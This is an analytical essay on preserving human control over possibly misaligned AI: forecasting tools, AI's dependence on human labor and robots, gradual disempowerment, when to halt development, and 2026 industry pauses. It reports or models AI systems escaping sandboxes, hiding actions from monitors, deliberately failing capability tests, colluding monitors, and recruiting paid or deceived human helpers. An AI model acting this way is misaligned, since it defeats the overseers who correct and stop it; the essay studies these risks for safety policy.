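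The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI would have the system answer as though it did not exist or its answer had no effect. This removes the choice between saving the bank and ruining it, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. In the 2026 version, software queries the predictor on what would happen if it published a forecast of 5%, then 90%, and so on. The software looks for forecasts that would come true if published and picks one by a rule people have written, such as choosing the one that does the least harm. The choice about the bank still exists, but people can now see who made it and why.

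Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once it was published. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 10%. When the published chance is lower, they use the road, and the real chance rises to 80%. The software would then publish the number closest to the real chance that results from publishing it. That number is just under 50%, which is wrong by about 30 percentage points. The software could also publish nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these "what if" questions is still an open problem.

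Consequence invariance is also meant to stop a predictor from steering events over many forecasts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where a forecast of "up" makes an upward move more likely. To keep the number near 10, a predictor would have to forecast "up" whenever it was below 10, including at 3 and −3. But their example is symmetric around zero, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes upward at 3 must push downward equally hard at −3. It therefore can't steer toward 10, though it could still steer toward zero. The protection depends on such symmetries, and real decisions may have few of them. The outcomes "the company buys more chips" and "the company buys fewer chips" differ in so many ways that consequence invariance might not constrain a predictor that favored one.

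People could test a predictor for steering by having it make a thousand forecasts, then publishing a random half and sealing the rest. Some differences between the two halves would not be evidence of steering, as in the case of the bank. But if the published forecasts kept leading to decisions that gave the AI more computing power, and the sealed ones would not have, its owners should stop using it.

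### General output and particular defensive jobs

Non-agentic tools probably can't match agents in general output for long. They come close where physical processes limit the speed of work or where software can check the results, but much valuable work consists of long series of decisions on a computer. In that work, human decisions account for more of the delay each time machines get faster, and firms that still rely on people to make them will be under pressure to stop. If Bengio succeeds in building an agent from an honest predictor, this disadvantage might disappear. But he would then have come close to solving alignment, so his success would not help in a world where nobody can solve it.

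Many defensive jobs require a particular result by a particular date, so the people doing them don't have to match agents' output. Suppose inspectors want to find hidden data centers in a million satellite images, and a narrow model marks 1% of the images as suspicious. If an analyst needs five minutes for each marked image, 21 analysts can go through all 10,000 in a week. An agent could do it in an hour, but that would matter only if somebody could build and fill a data center within the week. The inspectors can test the model by including images of sites they already know about and counting how many it misses.

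Tools could also help a great deal against an engineered disease. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Most of that time went into trials and manufacturing, which an agent could not simply have skipped. A narrow model that proposed better vaccines, together with factories built in advance, would give most of the benefit of an agent. Verifying critical software is another good use of tools.

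Tools work least well when people have to respond to an agent as it acts. An AI that can copy itself to another server in half an hour may have moved before an analyst has read the first warning. A predictor connected to a fixed response can act sooner, for example by disconnecting a server when the estimated chance of an intrusion passes 80%. It needs no plan, like a smoke detector that closes the fire doors. But an attacker who learned the rule could keep the estimate below 80%, or trigger the rule to shut down a hospital's computers. The defenders would have to keep changing the rule, and if they let an AI system do this at machine speed, they would be relying on an agent again.

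## AI's dependence on people for chips, power and physical work

Both AI agents and non-agentic tools run on machines that people build, power and repair. This dependence gives people some protection without any new law or invention. If an AI killed everyone who maintains its machines, it would eventually stop running, so an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive. But this would not deter an AI that misjudged how much it needed them, or one that could achieve its aim before the machines failed.

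### From quartz to a working chip

An AI chip begins as quartz. Machines do much of the routine work of making it, especially in chip factories, but people still take part in every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Crews dig up and crush quartz | Drill, blast, drive, repair the crushers |
| Refining | Furnaces turn quartz into silicon, which chemical plants purify | Supply fuel and chemicals, reline furnaces, fix leaks |
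| Wafers | Machines grow a large silicon crystal and slice it thinly | Set up the furnaces, replace worn parts, inspect |
| Chip factory | Machines print circuits on the wafers in hundreds of steps | Install, adjust and repair the machines |
| Assembly | Machines join chips to memory, and workers build servers | Fit parts, connect cables, test |
| Data center | Servers run the AI | Install servers, replace failed parts, maintain the cooling |
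| Electricity | Power stations and lines supply the data center | Build plants, deliver fuel, repair lines |

If people stopped working, some of the effects on an AI would be immediate and others would take years. A gas power station stops within hours of losing its fuel, but a nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, and solar panels can work for decades with little attention. If nobody made new chips and 10% of the remaining ones failed each year, an AI would still have half of them after six and a half years. An AI with solar panels, batteries and spare parts could therefore outlast a long strike, and might use the time to learn to operate without human workers.

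### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every person suddenly dropped dead. At first it might only make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would need robots to do all the work in the table. It would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short, cope with pollution from its own factories and protect its equipment from solar storms.

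Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on its abilities and on what people have handed over to it. If people still built and maintained power stations by hand, even a very capable AI might fail to keep the grid running after those people died, because it would have no robots in place. But Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. AI companies and chipmakers would be racing to produce more at lower cost.

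In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate the reasons for their different forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. His median is 50 years.

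### Hands, repairs and factory knowledge

Humanoid robots are not very useful yet, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software. Developers have begun to train robots by imitation and by trial and error, and she expects this to produce general physical skills, much as broad training on text produced models that could write essays and program. If she is right, better software could quickly make thousands of existing robots useful.

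Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, a task that is harder for a robot than dancing. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, recalls an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that developers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's touch. Other sensors might make up for this, as they do in self-driving cars, which measure distances with lasers because their cameras are worse than human eyes. Lee also concedes that people could redesign machines for clumsy robots, for example with bigger knobs.

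Lee is more worried about reliability. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects repairs and thin profits are part of the reason. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would have the same problem, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut.

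The need for repairs could keep an AI dependent on many people. If ten million robots each broke down once a week, and each repair took a technician four hours, the fleet would need a million full-time technicians. With one breakdown a year, it would need about 19,000. But if robots could do the repairs, one working 100 hours a week could maintain 25 others, so even weekly breakdowns would occupy only 4% of the fleet. Lee argues that such robots might never earn a profit. An AI trying to survive might accept that loss, but companies would have to build the robots first, and would do so only if they expected a profit.

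Chip factories also rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies may train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that AI may learn well enough to work it out from textbooks and experiments, badly at first and then better.

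The first reply depends on how much chipmakers would gain from replacing people. Lee doubts that factories would run much faster without them, since machines probably do most of the routine tasks already. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helped it open factories faster would be very valuable. Cotra seems right, which means the shortage of skilled workers that protects people now also gives companies a reason to replace those workers.

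### How many robots there are, and what they do

Factories are producing many more humanoid robots than a year ago, but nobody knows exactly how many. Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) estimates the worldwide total for 2025 at about 13,000. For the first half of 2026, two research firms counted 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from China alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). An industry official quoted in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) puts China's figure above 40,000.

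Some of the disagreement may come from what people count as a humanoid. Agibot, the largest seller, counts robots with a human-shaped torso on wheels, and its rival Unitree objects to this. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree's total as of August includes only robots with two legs.

Few of these robots do work that an AI would need to survive. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 34% of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, 27% to research and collecting training data, and 19% to guiding people in public places. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 18%, or roughly 3,900 robots, and some of the factory robots are still being tested. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites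 a different firm's finding that over 70% of shipments had industrial or commercial uses. The two findings may be compatible, because a robot that greets shoppers could count as commercial.

Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate the growth in robot production, as they would for solar panels. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives a forecast of more than 50,000 humanoid robots for 2026. If output doubled every year from 50,000 and no robots wore out, there would be ten million by 2033 and 100 million by 2036. The firm that WAM cites expects slower growth, from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, or 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach ten million around the end of 2034 and 100 million in 2039.

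Lee accepts that production becomes predictable once a good design exists. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, which is not much slower than in these calculations. But he doesn't think anyone has such a prototype yet, and he finds it hard to predict when someone will. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very difficult to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Even with a million robots, an AI would still depend on people if the robots couldn't do tasks such as threading a cable through a wall.

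AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines AI systems in a data center directing laboratory research until they have tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She does not think anyone can show that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AI would probably find some way to replace human labor, but thinks it might take decades to develop such a different technology. Governments could not detect this route by counting robots, so they would have to watch laboratories as well as factories.

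### Paid, deceived and coerced helpers

An AI could stop needing people's goodwill long before it stopped needing their labor. Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes how an AI without a body could recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or by promising to treat them well once it was in charge. These allies could then rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only a person's property. The Mythos model that created fake online identities was already trying to deceive people into helping it.

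Most of the workers supplying a misaligned AI would not have to be its allies. A copper miner in Chile, for example, sells to a trader and never learns whose power lines the copper ends up in. Workers who did not know they were supplying a misaligned AI could not organize to refuse.

Skilled workers are harder to replace, but an AI might supply the skill. Cotra describes people wearing head cameras and earpieces who do unskilled physical work while an AI tells them which bolt to turn. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

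Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to sustain AI systems if an AI were in charge. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's systems. She thinks the number could plausibly fall to thousands once millions of robots do most of the work. Lee thinks it would still take far more than a thousand, probably tens of millions, though he is unsure of the exact figure. Many jobs need a person for the 1% that a robot can't do, and these jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable.

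Paying ten million workers $50,000 each would cost $500 billion a year, while paying a thousand would cost $50 million. If one adult in a thousand were willing to work knowingly for a misaligned AI, that would be about six million people worldwide, which is fewer than Lee thinks an AI would need but thousands of times more than Cotra's lower figure. If the number of workers an AI needs fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, most of the protection that comes from its dependence on people could disappear, even if robots never learned to do the remaining jobs.

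### Giving the advantage away

People may also hand over their work voluntarily, because AI does it better or at lower cost. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues called the loss of influence that could follow "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content.

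A government could come to favor the owners of data centers over its residents without any AI plotting against anyone. Suppose a country gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI takes over the jobs, more of the revenue comes from a few companies that own data centers. One dry summer there isn't enough electricity for both the data centers and people's air conditioning. The government can no longer risk offending the companies, whereas the residents pay little tax and can't strike because they have no jobs. It gives the companies priority, they grow, and the next such decision is easier.

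In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes how the argument extends to culture. AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and could learn to exploit people's weaknesses. People might then come to approve of handing over decisions, so changes in the economy, government and culture would reinforce one another. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin that this could happen even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. He puts the chance of losing much of what people value by 2100 at 70% to 80%, a personal judgment that is more precise than the argument supports.

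*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people who lose their wages would not necessarily lose their wealth. They would still own companies, land and chips, and AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People would also remain the audience for the culture AI produced. A small group of owners might end up with nearly all the power, but the essay finds little reason to expect this group to lose control too, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them of the danger. It considers an outcome in which AI is aligned but everyone is disempowered about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

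This is a strong objection if people can align AI, but much of it fails if they can't. A misaligned adviser might deliberately invest its client's money badly, or hide the danger that, according to the essay, it would reveal. The essay itself gives the argument much more weight in that case, because competition would then push people to rely on misaligned AI, and their wealth and official positions would protect them far less. Ownership can also become a formality. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend them.

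The essay also suggests that people could respond to problems as they appear, since gradual changes leave time to study them. But some responses stop working if people wait. A general strike, which would be powerful while people did most of the work, would have no effect once machines could do all of it, so people would have the least power to reverse the change when its effects were most obvious.

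Jedlička makes a different objection, that the argument includes the processes that make disempowerment worse but none that would slow it, such as protest movements, political conflict and changes in how people think about AI. In the example of the dry summer, residents who lost their air conditioning would probably be furious and might vote the government out. Such resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could still fail, because companies might move their data centers to another country.

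### Measuring how dependent AI still is

Cotra would like someone to map everything involved in producing and running AI, and to record what people and machines do at each stage. Researchers could then estimate how many people an AI population of a given size needs, and track that number every year. No such count seems to exist, so she and Lee have to guess.

Total employment would be a misleading measure of AI's dependence on people, because it can stay the same while that dependence falls. If automation cut the labor needed for each chip by 99% while production rose a hundredfold, the industry would employ as many people as before. But an AI that only wanted to maintain the original number of chips could manage with 1% of those workers. Lee expects something like this to happen, with machines taking over 95% to 99% of a job while companies expand and hire people to do the rest.

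Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposes three milestones based on how much output an industry would lose without people. Farming today would lose all its output, since tractors need people to operate them.

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines can keep an industry going without people, however badly.
- **Parity** comes when an industry would lose more output without its AI than without its people.
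- **Supremacy** means that removing people would increase output, as in chess, where a person only gets in a computer's way.

Adequacy, the point at which AI could do the work without people, even if only just, matters most in the production of AI, because after that people can no longer count on AI needing them. Cotra warns that this point will be hard to recognize, because nobody would test it by handing an entire industry to machines that could barely run it.

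Governments could get partial evidence of this dependence by asking factories and power stations to run unattended during planned tests. If a chip factory needed human help within an hour in one test, but could run for a month without it three years later, its dependence would be falling quickly, even if it still employed the same staff. Other useful figures include how long robots work between repairs, how many of those repairs other robots do, and how well robot hands perform on standard tasks. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, because he thinks specialized robots will keep needing people beside them. Cotra would count any automation that replaced human work in the supply chain.

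### What it would cost to keep people necessary

Governments could try to preserve this dependence by limiting automation or requiring people to operate certain plants. The wages alone might not cost much. If a factory made $20 billion worth of chips a year and had to pay 5,000 workers $100,000 each to do jobs that robots could do, the rule would cost $500 million a year, or 2.5% of output. The cost would be much higher if a shortage of workers prevented companies from opening new factories. It would probably be modest if Lee is right to doubt the gains from automation, but large if Cotra is right about unmet demand.

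Protecting a few essential jobs would be cheaper than restricting automation everywhere. For example, governments could let robots pack groceries but require people to repair chipmaking machines and reconnect power lines. Chip and power plants would have to be physically unable to run without their staff, for instance because some valves could only be turned by hand. Having an employee press "approve" beside an automatic valve would not be enough. Workers would also need regular practice to keep their skills.

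If an AI depended on only 500 repair technicians, it could try to bribe or threaten them, or record their work until it could replace them. Spreading the work among 50,000 people in several countries would make this harder, but it would cost more and give more people access to sensitive equipment. Governments would also have to prevent the AI from stockpiling parts or power, because a technician's refusal to work would matter little if the AI had ten years of spare parts.

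If one country kept people working in its chip factories and power stations while a rival automated its own, AI could depend on the rival's machines instead, and the first country would have paid higher prices for little protection. An agreement to limit automation would therefore need inspections, as an agreement on chips would. Inspectors could check a power station's repair shop for robots more easily than they could judge what a model was doing, but they would have to visit far more sites than if they were inspecting only data centers.

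## Deciding when to stop AI development, and what to do with the time gained

People can stop AI development only while they control the chips and AI depends on human workers. A government that knows where the chips are can halt training quickly, but an order to stop will achieve little once AI can run on hidden machines that robots repair. Waiting also has benefits, because people get more use from AI and learn more about the danger. They therefore have to decide when to stop, and an AI whose goals conflict with stopping has reasons to make that decision harder.

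### Promises an AI would have no reason to keep

An AI that expects to grow stronger could offer people a share of the gains if they let it continue. Mohseni extends the bargaining model to two periods to show why people might refuse, even when the offer would benefit both sides.

Suppose people and an AI together produce 100 units a year, of which people get 30. If people let the AI become more capable, the total will rise to 1,000, and the AI promises them 50. Both would gain, since the AI's share would also rise, from 70 to 950. But by then the AI may no longer need people, so it could give them 5 units and keep the rest. People who foresee this will halt its development and keep their 30 units, and both sides will miss the gain.

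If the AI could bind itself to give people the 50 units, they could safely let development continue. But whatever enforces the promise has to hold against an AI that may later be smart enough to get around it. Mohseni advises people to build such a device while they can still halt development, because the terms of any later one would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. One candidate is a lock that stops chips from working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. It would hold the AI to its promise only as long as the AI needed those chips and could not remove the lock. Without a device that lasts, people should judge an offer by what the AI will have reason to give them later, rather than by what it promises today.

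### Rules that give AI a reason to hide its abilities

Halting any AI that tests show to be highly capable gives a capable AI an incentive to fail the tests deliberately if its goals depend on avoiding a halt.

If continuing is worth 100 to an AI, and evaluators catch 60% of attempts to hide an ability, then hiding has an expected value of 40. The AI will therefore hide the ability if doing so sets it back by less than 40. If evaluators caught 95% of attempts, the expected value would be only 5. Mohseni shows that when the setback is small enough, every highly capable AI hides its ability. Strong and weak models then get the same scores, so people can't use the tests to decide which ones to halt.

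This result assumes that people let an AI continue when they cannot tell how capable it is, which makes sense only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare. If people believed that most new models were dangerous, they would halt them all, and an AI would gain nothing by hiding its capabilities. The result also assumes that the AI can underperform on purpose. Mohseni cites research showing that people can already get language models to do this.

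An aligned AI would also hide its abilities if it valued continuing and expected people to halt it, so catching a model hiding its abilities doesn't prove that it is misaligned. The tests are still useful when a model passes them. Breaking into a well-defended network proves that a model can do so, while failing is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### What else a halt could depend on

Mohseni recommends basing a decision to halt on more than capability. Governments could also use facts that a model has less control over, such as how much computation went into training it. A model cannot hide this by answering test questions badly, although any limit on training computation has to fall as training methods improve.

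The trigger could also be based on how much AI still depends on people. For example, governments could agree to halt training once a chip factory had run unattended for a month in a planned test. But the test might come too late, since by then companies could have robots ready for many other factories.

A halt could also depend on how much AI research is automated. IFP, a think tank, considers the popular term "pacing" too vague and proposes an "if-then" rule instead. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere.

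In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, propose a way to measure how well people still oversee the research. A company would plant flaws in the work of AI agents, such as a hidden way into a program, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security runs a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the screens of baggage scanners. If a company planted 200 flaws and 40 went unnoticed, regulators could require it to slow down until fewer did. The test probably makes oversight look better than it is, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

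The simplest rule is a waiting period for every new model, so that a model gains nothing by hiding its abilities. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei also suggested that the law could require 60 to 90 days. If a company develops a new generation every 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation's development by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by at most 50% to 75%. The real delay would be shorter, because older models would keep doing research during the wait.

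Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a rule is better than one based on capability alone, because a developer can respond by improving its safeguards. But a model still has a reason to appear less capable if that lets it avoid the stricter requirements.

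### Why careful companies and states lose ground

Keeping people in charge slows AI research, as it does other work that people share with machines. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people to respond, so removing the wait would make the sessions five times as fast.

The companies also expect an early lead to grow, because a better model can help build its successor. Anthropic warned investors before its November stock market listing that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes the resulting problem that nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead, even if everyone privately agrees that racing without strong safety guarantees is madness.

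The remedy depends on what the companies want. If each would slow down as long as the others did, they mainly need proof that the others are complying. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, independent experts with the same access as employees, could provide that proof. But if a company would rather race even when its rivals slow down, that proof will not stop it, and a government would have to impose penalties.

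Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety. When job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety. This is a poor trade if the best safety practices remain inadequate, as they would if nobody could align AI.

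Barnett points out that states have the same problem. Without inspections, a government might allow riskier research simply because it suspected a rival of doing so.

### Deterring a race between states

States that do not trust each other enough for a treaty might still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb the data centers if these failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would have good reason to do this whether they expected the state to control its AI or lose control of it.

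Deterrence works by making a race less likely to succeed. Say a state has a 60% chance of winning the race if nobody interferes. If rivals always notice the project and their sabotage works 90% of the time, its chance falls to 6%. If they notice only half of such projects, its chance is 33%, which may be enough to tempt it. Rivals therefore need good intelligence as well as the means to attack.

This strategy suits a world without aligned AI, because it relies on people's ability to damage one another's machines. Large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. But the strategy becomes less effective if developers can train dangerous models on small, scattered clusters, or if a model improves its successors without any visible new construction. States also have to roughly agree on what would provoke an attack, because a government that thought it was running an ordinary training project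 might treat sabotage as an act of war.

Threats of attack may also fail to prevent a slower danger. If two states improve their AI at the same pace, neither may see a sudden bid for dominance that would justify an attack, and both could end up with misaligned AI. To prevent this, each would have to treat the other's research as dangerous even when it gave neither a lead.

### Handing AI research over to AI

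Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the process by which companies turn AI research over to AI agents, until people no longer direct, carry out, review or authorize any of it. They describe how far this has gone in three kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Carrying out research | Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents for each workday of a person. |
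| Reviewing it | AI monitors do most of the checking. People at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that the monitors flag. |
| Making decisions | People still set the main directions and decide on large training runs and releases. |

The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so the 50 that people review are about one in every one to two million. At that rate, people would need about two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags, though a company could presumably work faster in an emergency. In one case, OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but no one stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

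The main concern in the paper is that a misaligned agent could train a misaligned successor and sabotage the tests meant to reveal the problem. The successor would be more capable and could do the same. Standard tests might not detect misalignment, since they recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

AI monitors may also fail when people most need them. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which some leave people a quarter of the resources and the others leave them nothing. If monitors catch 80% of the second kind and take half the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 40%, which is more than the extra quarter these AIs keep. But if the monitors come from the same population and the misaligned ones report nobody, fewer offenders get caught as misalignment spreads. Once more than 37.5% of the AIs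 are misaligned, the expected penalty falls below a quarter, and the misaligned AIs take over. If nobody can align AI, the misaligned share is above this threshold from the start, and people would need monitors from outside the population, such as human reviewers or simple software.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and the summary concludes from this that AI increasingly makes important decisions. But on Anthropic's scale, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. The paper also acknowledges that people still make the most consequential decisions. All these figures come from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to measure it.

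The direction is still clear, and according to the paper, the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. Governments that want people to keep making the final decisions could require a list of decisions that a company may never delegate. They could then mix flawed proposals in with real ones to test whether managers reject them.

### Does progress feed on itself?

How long people have to decide depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

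Other measures also show faster progress, though the evidence suggests different causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the finding is not direct evidence that AI was speeding up research. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that found Anthropic's internal AI is probably helping the company's models improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they improved between March 2024 and October 2025.

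Counts of code overstate how much research has sped up, because researchers also have to choose good ideas and wait for chips to run their experiments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. If code had been the only limit on research, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

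Faster progress may not be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no additional people or computing power. This requires each 1% gain in the efficiency of AI training to raise the yearly output of further gains by more than 1%. Part of that increase comes from earlier discoveries that make new ones easier, and part from more capable AI doing more research. If earlier discoveries contribute 0.5% and better AI contributes 0.3%, the total is 0.8% and progress slows. If better AI contributes 0.7% instead, the total is 1.2% and progress speeds up.

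By their rough estimate, AI does not yet contribute enough, but its contribution is growing. They also argue that progress need not explode once AI does all the research. Ideas may get harder to find, or AI may run short of data or of chips for experiments. AI could also become very good at making training more efficient without improving as much at other work.

If chips for experiments are the main bottleneck, people can slow AI's self-improvement by limiting chips, even if AI agents do all the research. These limits will achieve less if the agents can make progress by thinking alone. Researchers could test this by giving agents different amounts of computing power for experiments and comparing how much they discover.

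Whether AI speeds up AI research could make a large difference to how much warning people get. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. If a dangerous model is three doublings away, people have a year to prepare. If using AI for the research halves the doubling time, they have six months. Once governments had finished negotiating the draft treaty on chips, it would give countries four months just to find their existing clusters.

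### Whether developers stopped in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, usually after something went wrong. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training because an unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources toward safety. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI, but its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

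In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that some flaws had let agents move between systems and reach the live internet.

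The pause therefore achieved something, but outsiders could not confirm how much. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

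KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorized behavior. Stopping a release protects customers, but it does not by itself prevent a company from using the model for its own research.

Anthropic's record on pausing is mixed. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This resembles the commitment problem in Mohseni's model, since a promise to stop is easiest to make before there is much to lose by stopping. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular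 incident had caused the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original November date or the new January one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay probably occurred. But the company decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Two new models came out on November 9, during the delay.

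Many employees of AI companies want more than voluntary pauses. In July, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter asks for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

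The American government has not required a pause in AI development. In September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, though he signed a voluntary safety accord with leading companies. The United States and China have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

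These cases show that companies will pause for days or weeks to try to fix a problem they can identify, but they are poor evidence that companies would pause for years over a problem nobody knew how to solve. Most of the pauses also followed behavior that people had noticed. A misaligned AI that behaved well until people could no longer stop it would give companies no such reason to pause.

### If alignment comes late

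If researchers will eventually learn to align AI, people only need to keep their advantages until then. The basic case for slowing down, given in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that in some realistic scenarios everyone will be killed or disempowered unless alignment research gets more time. Critics who accept that such scenarios are possible still have to explain why restraint would fail or do more harm than good.

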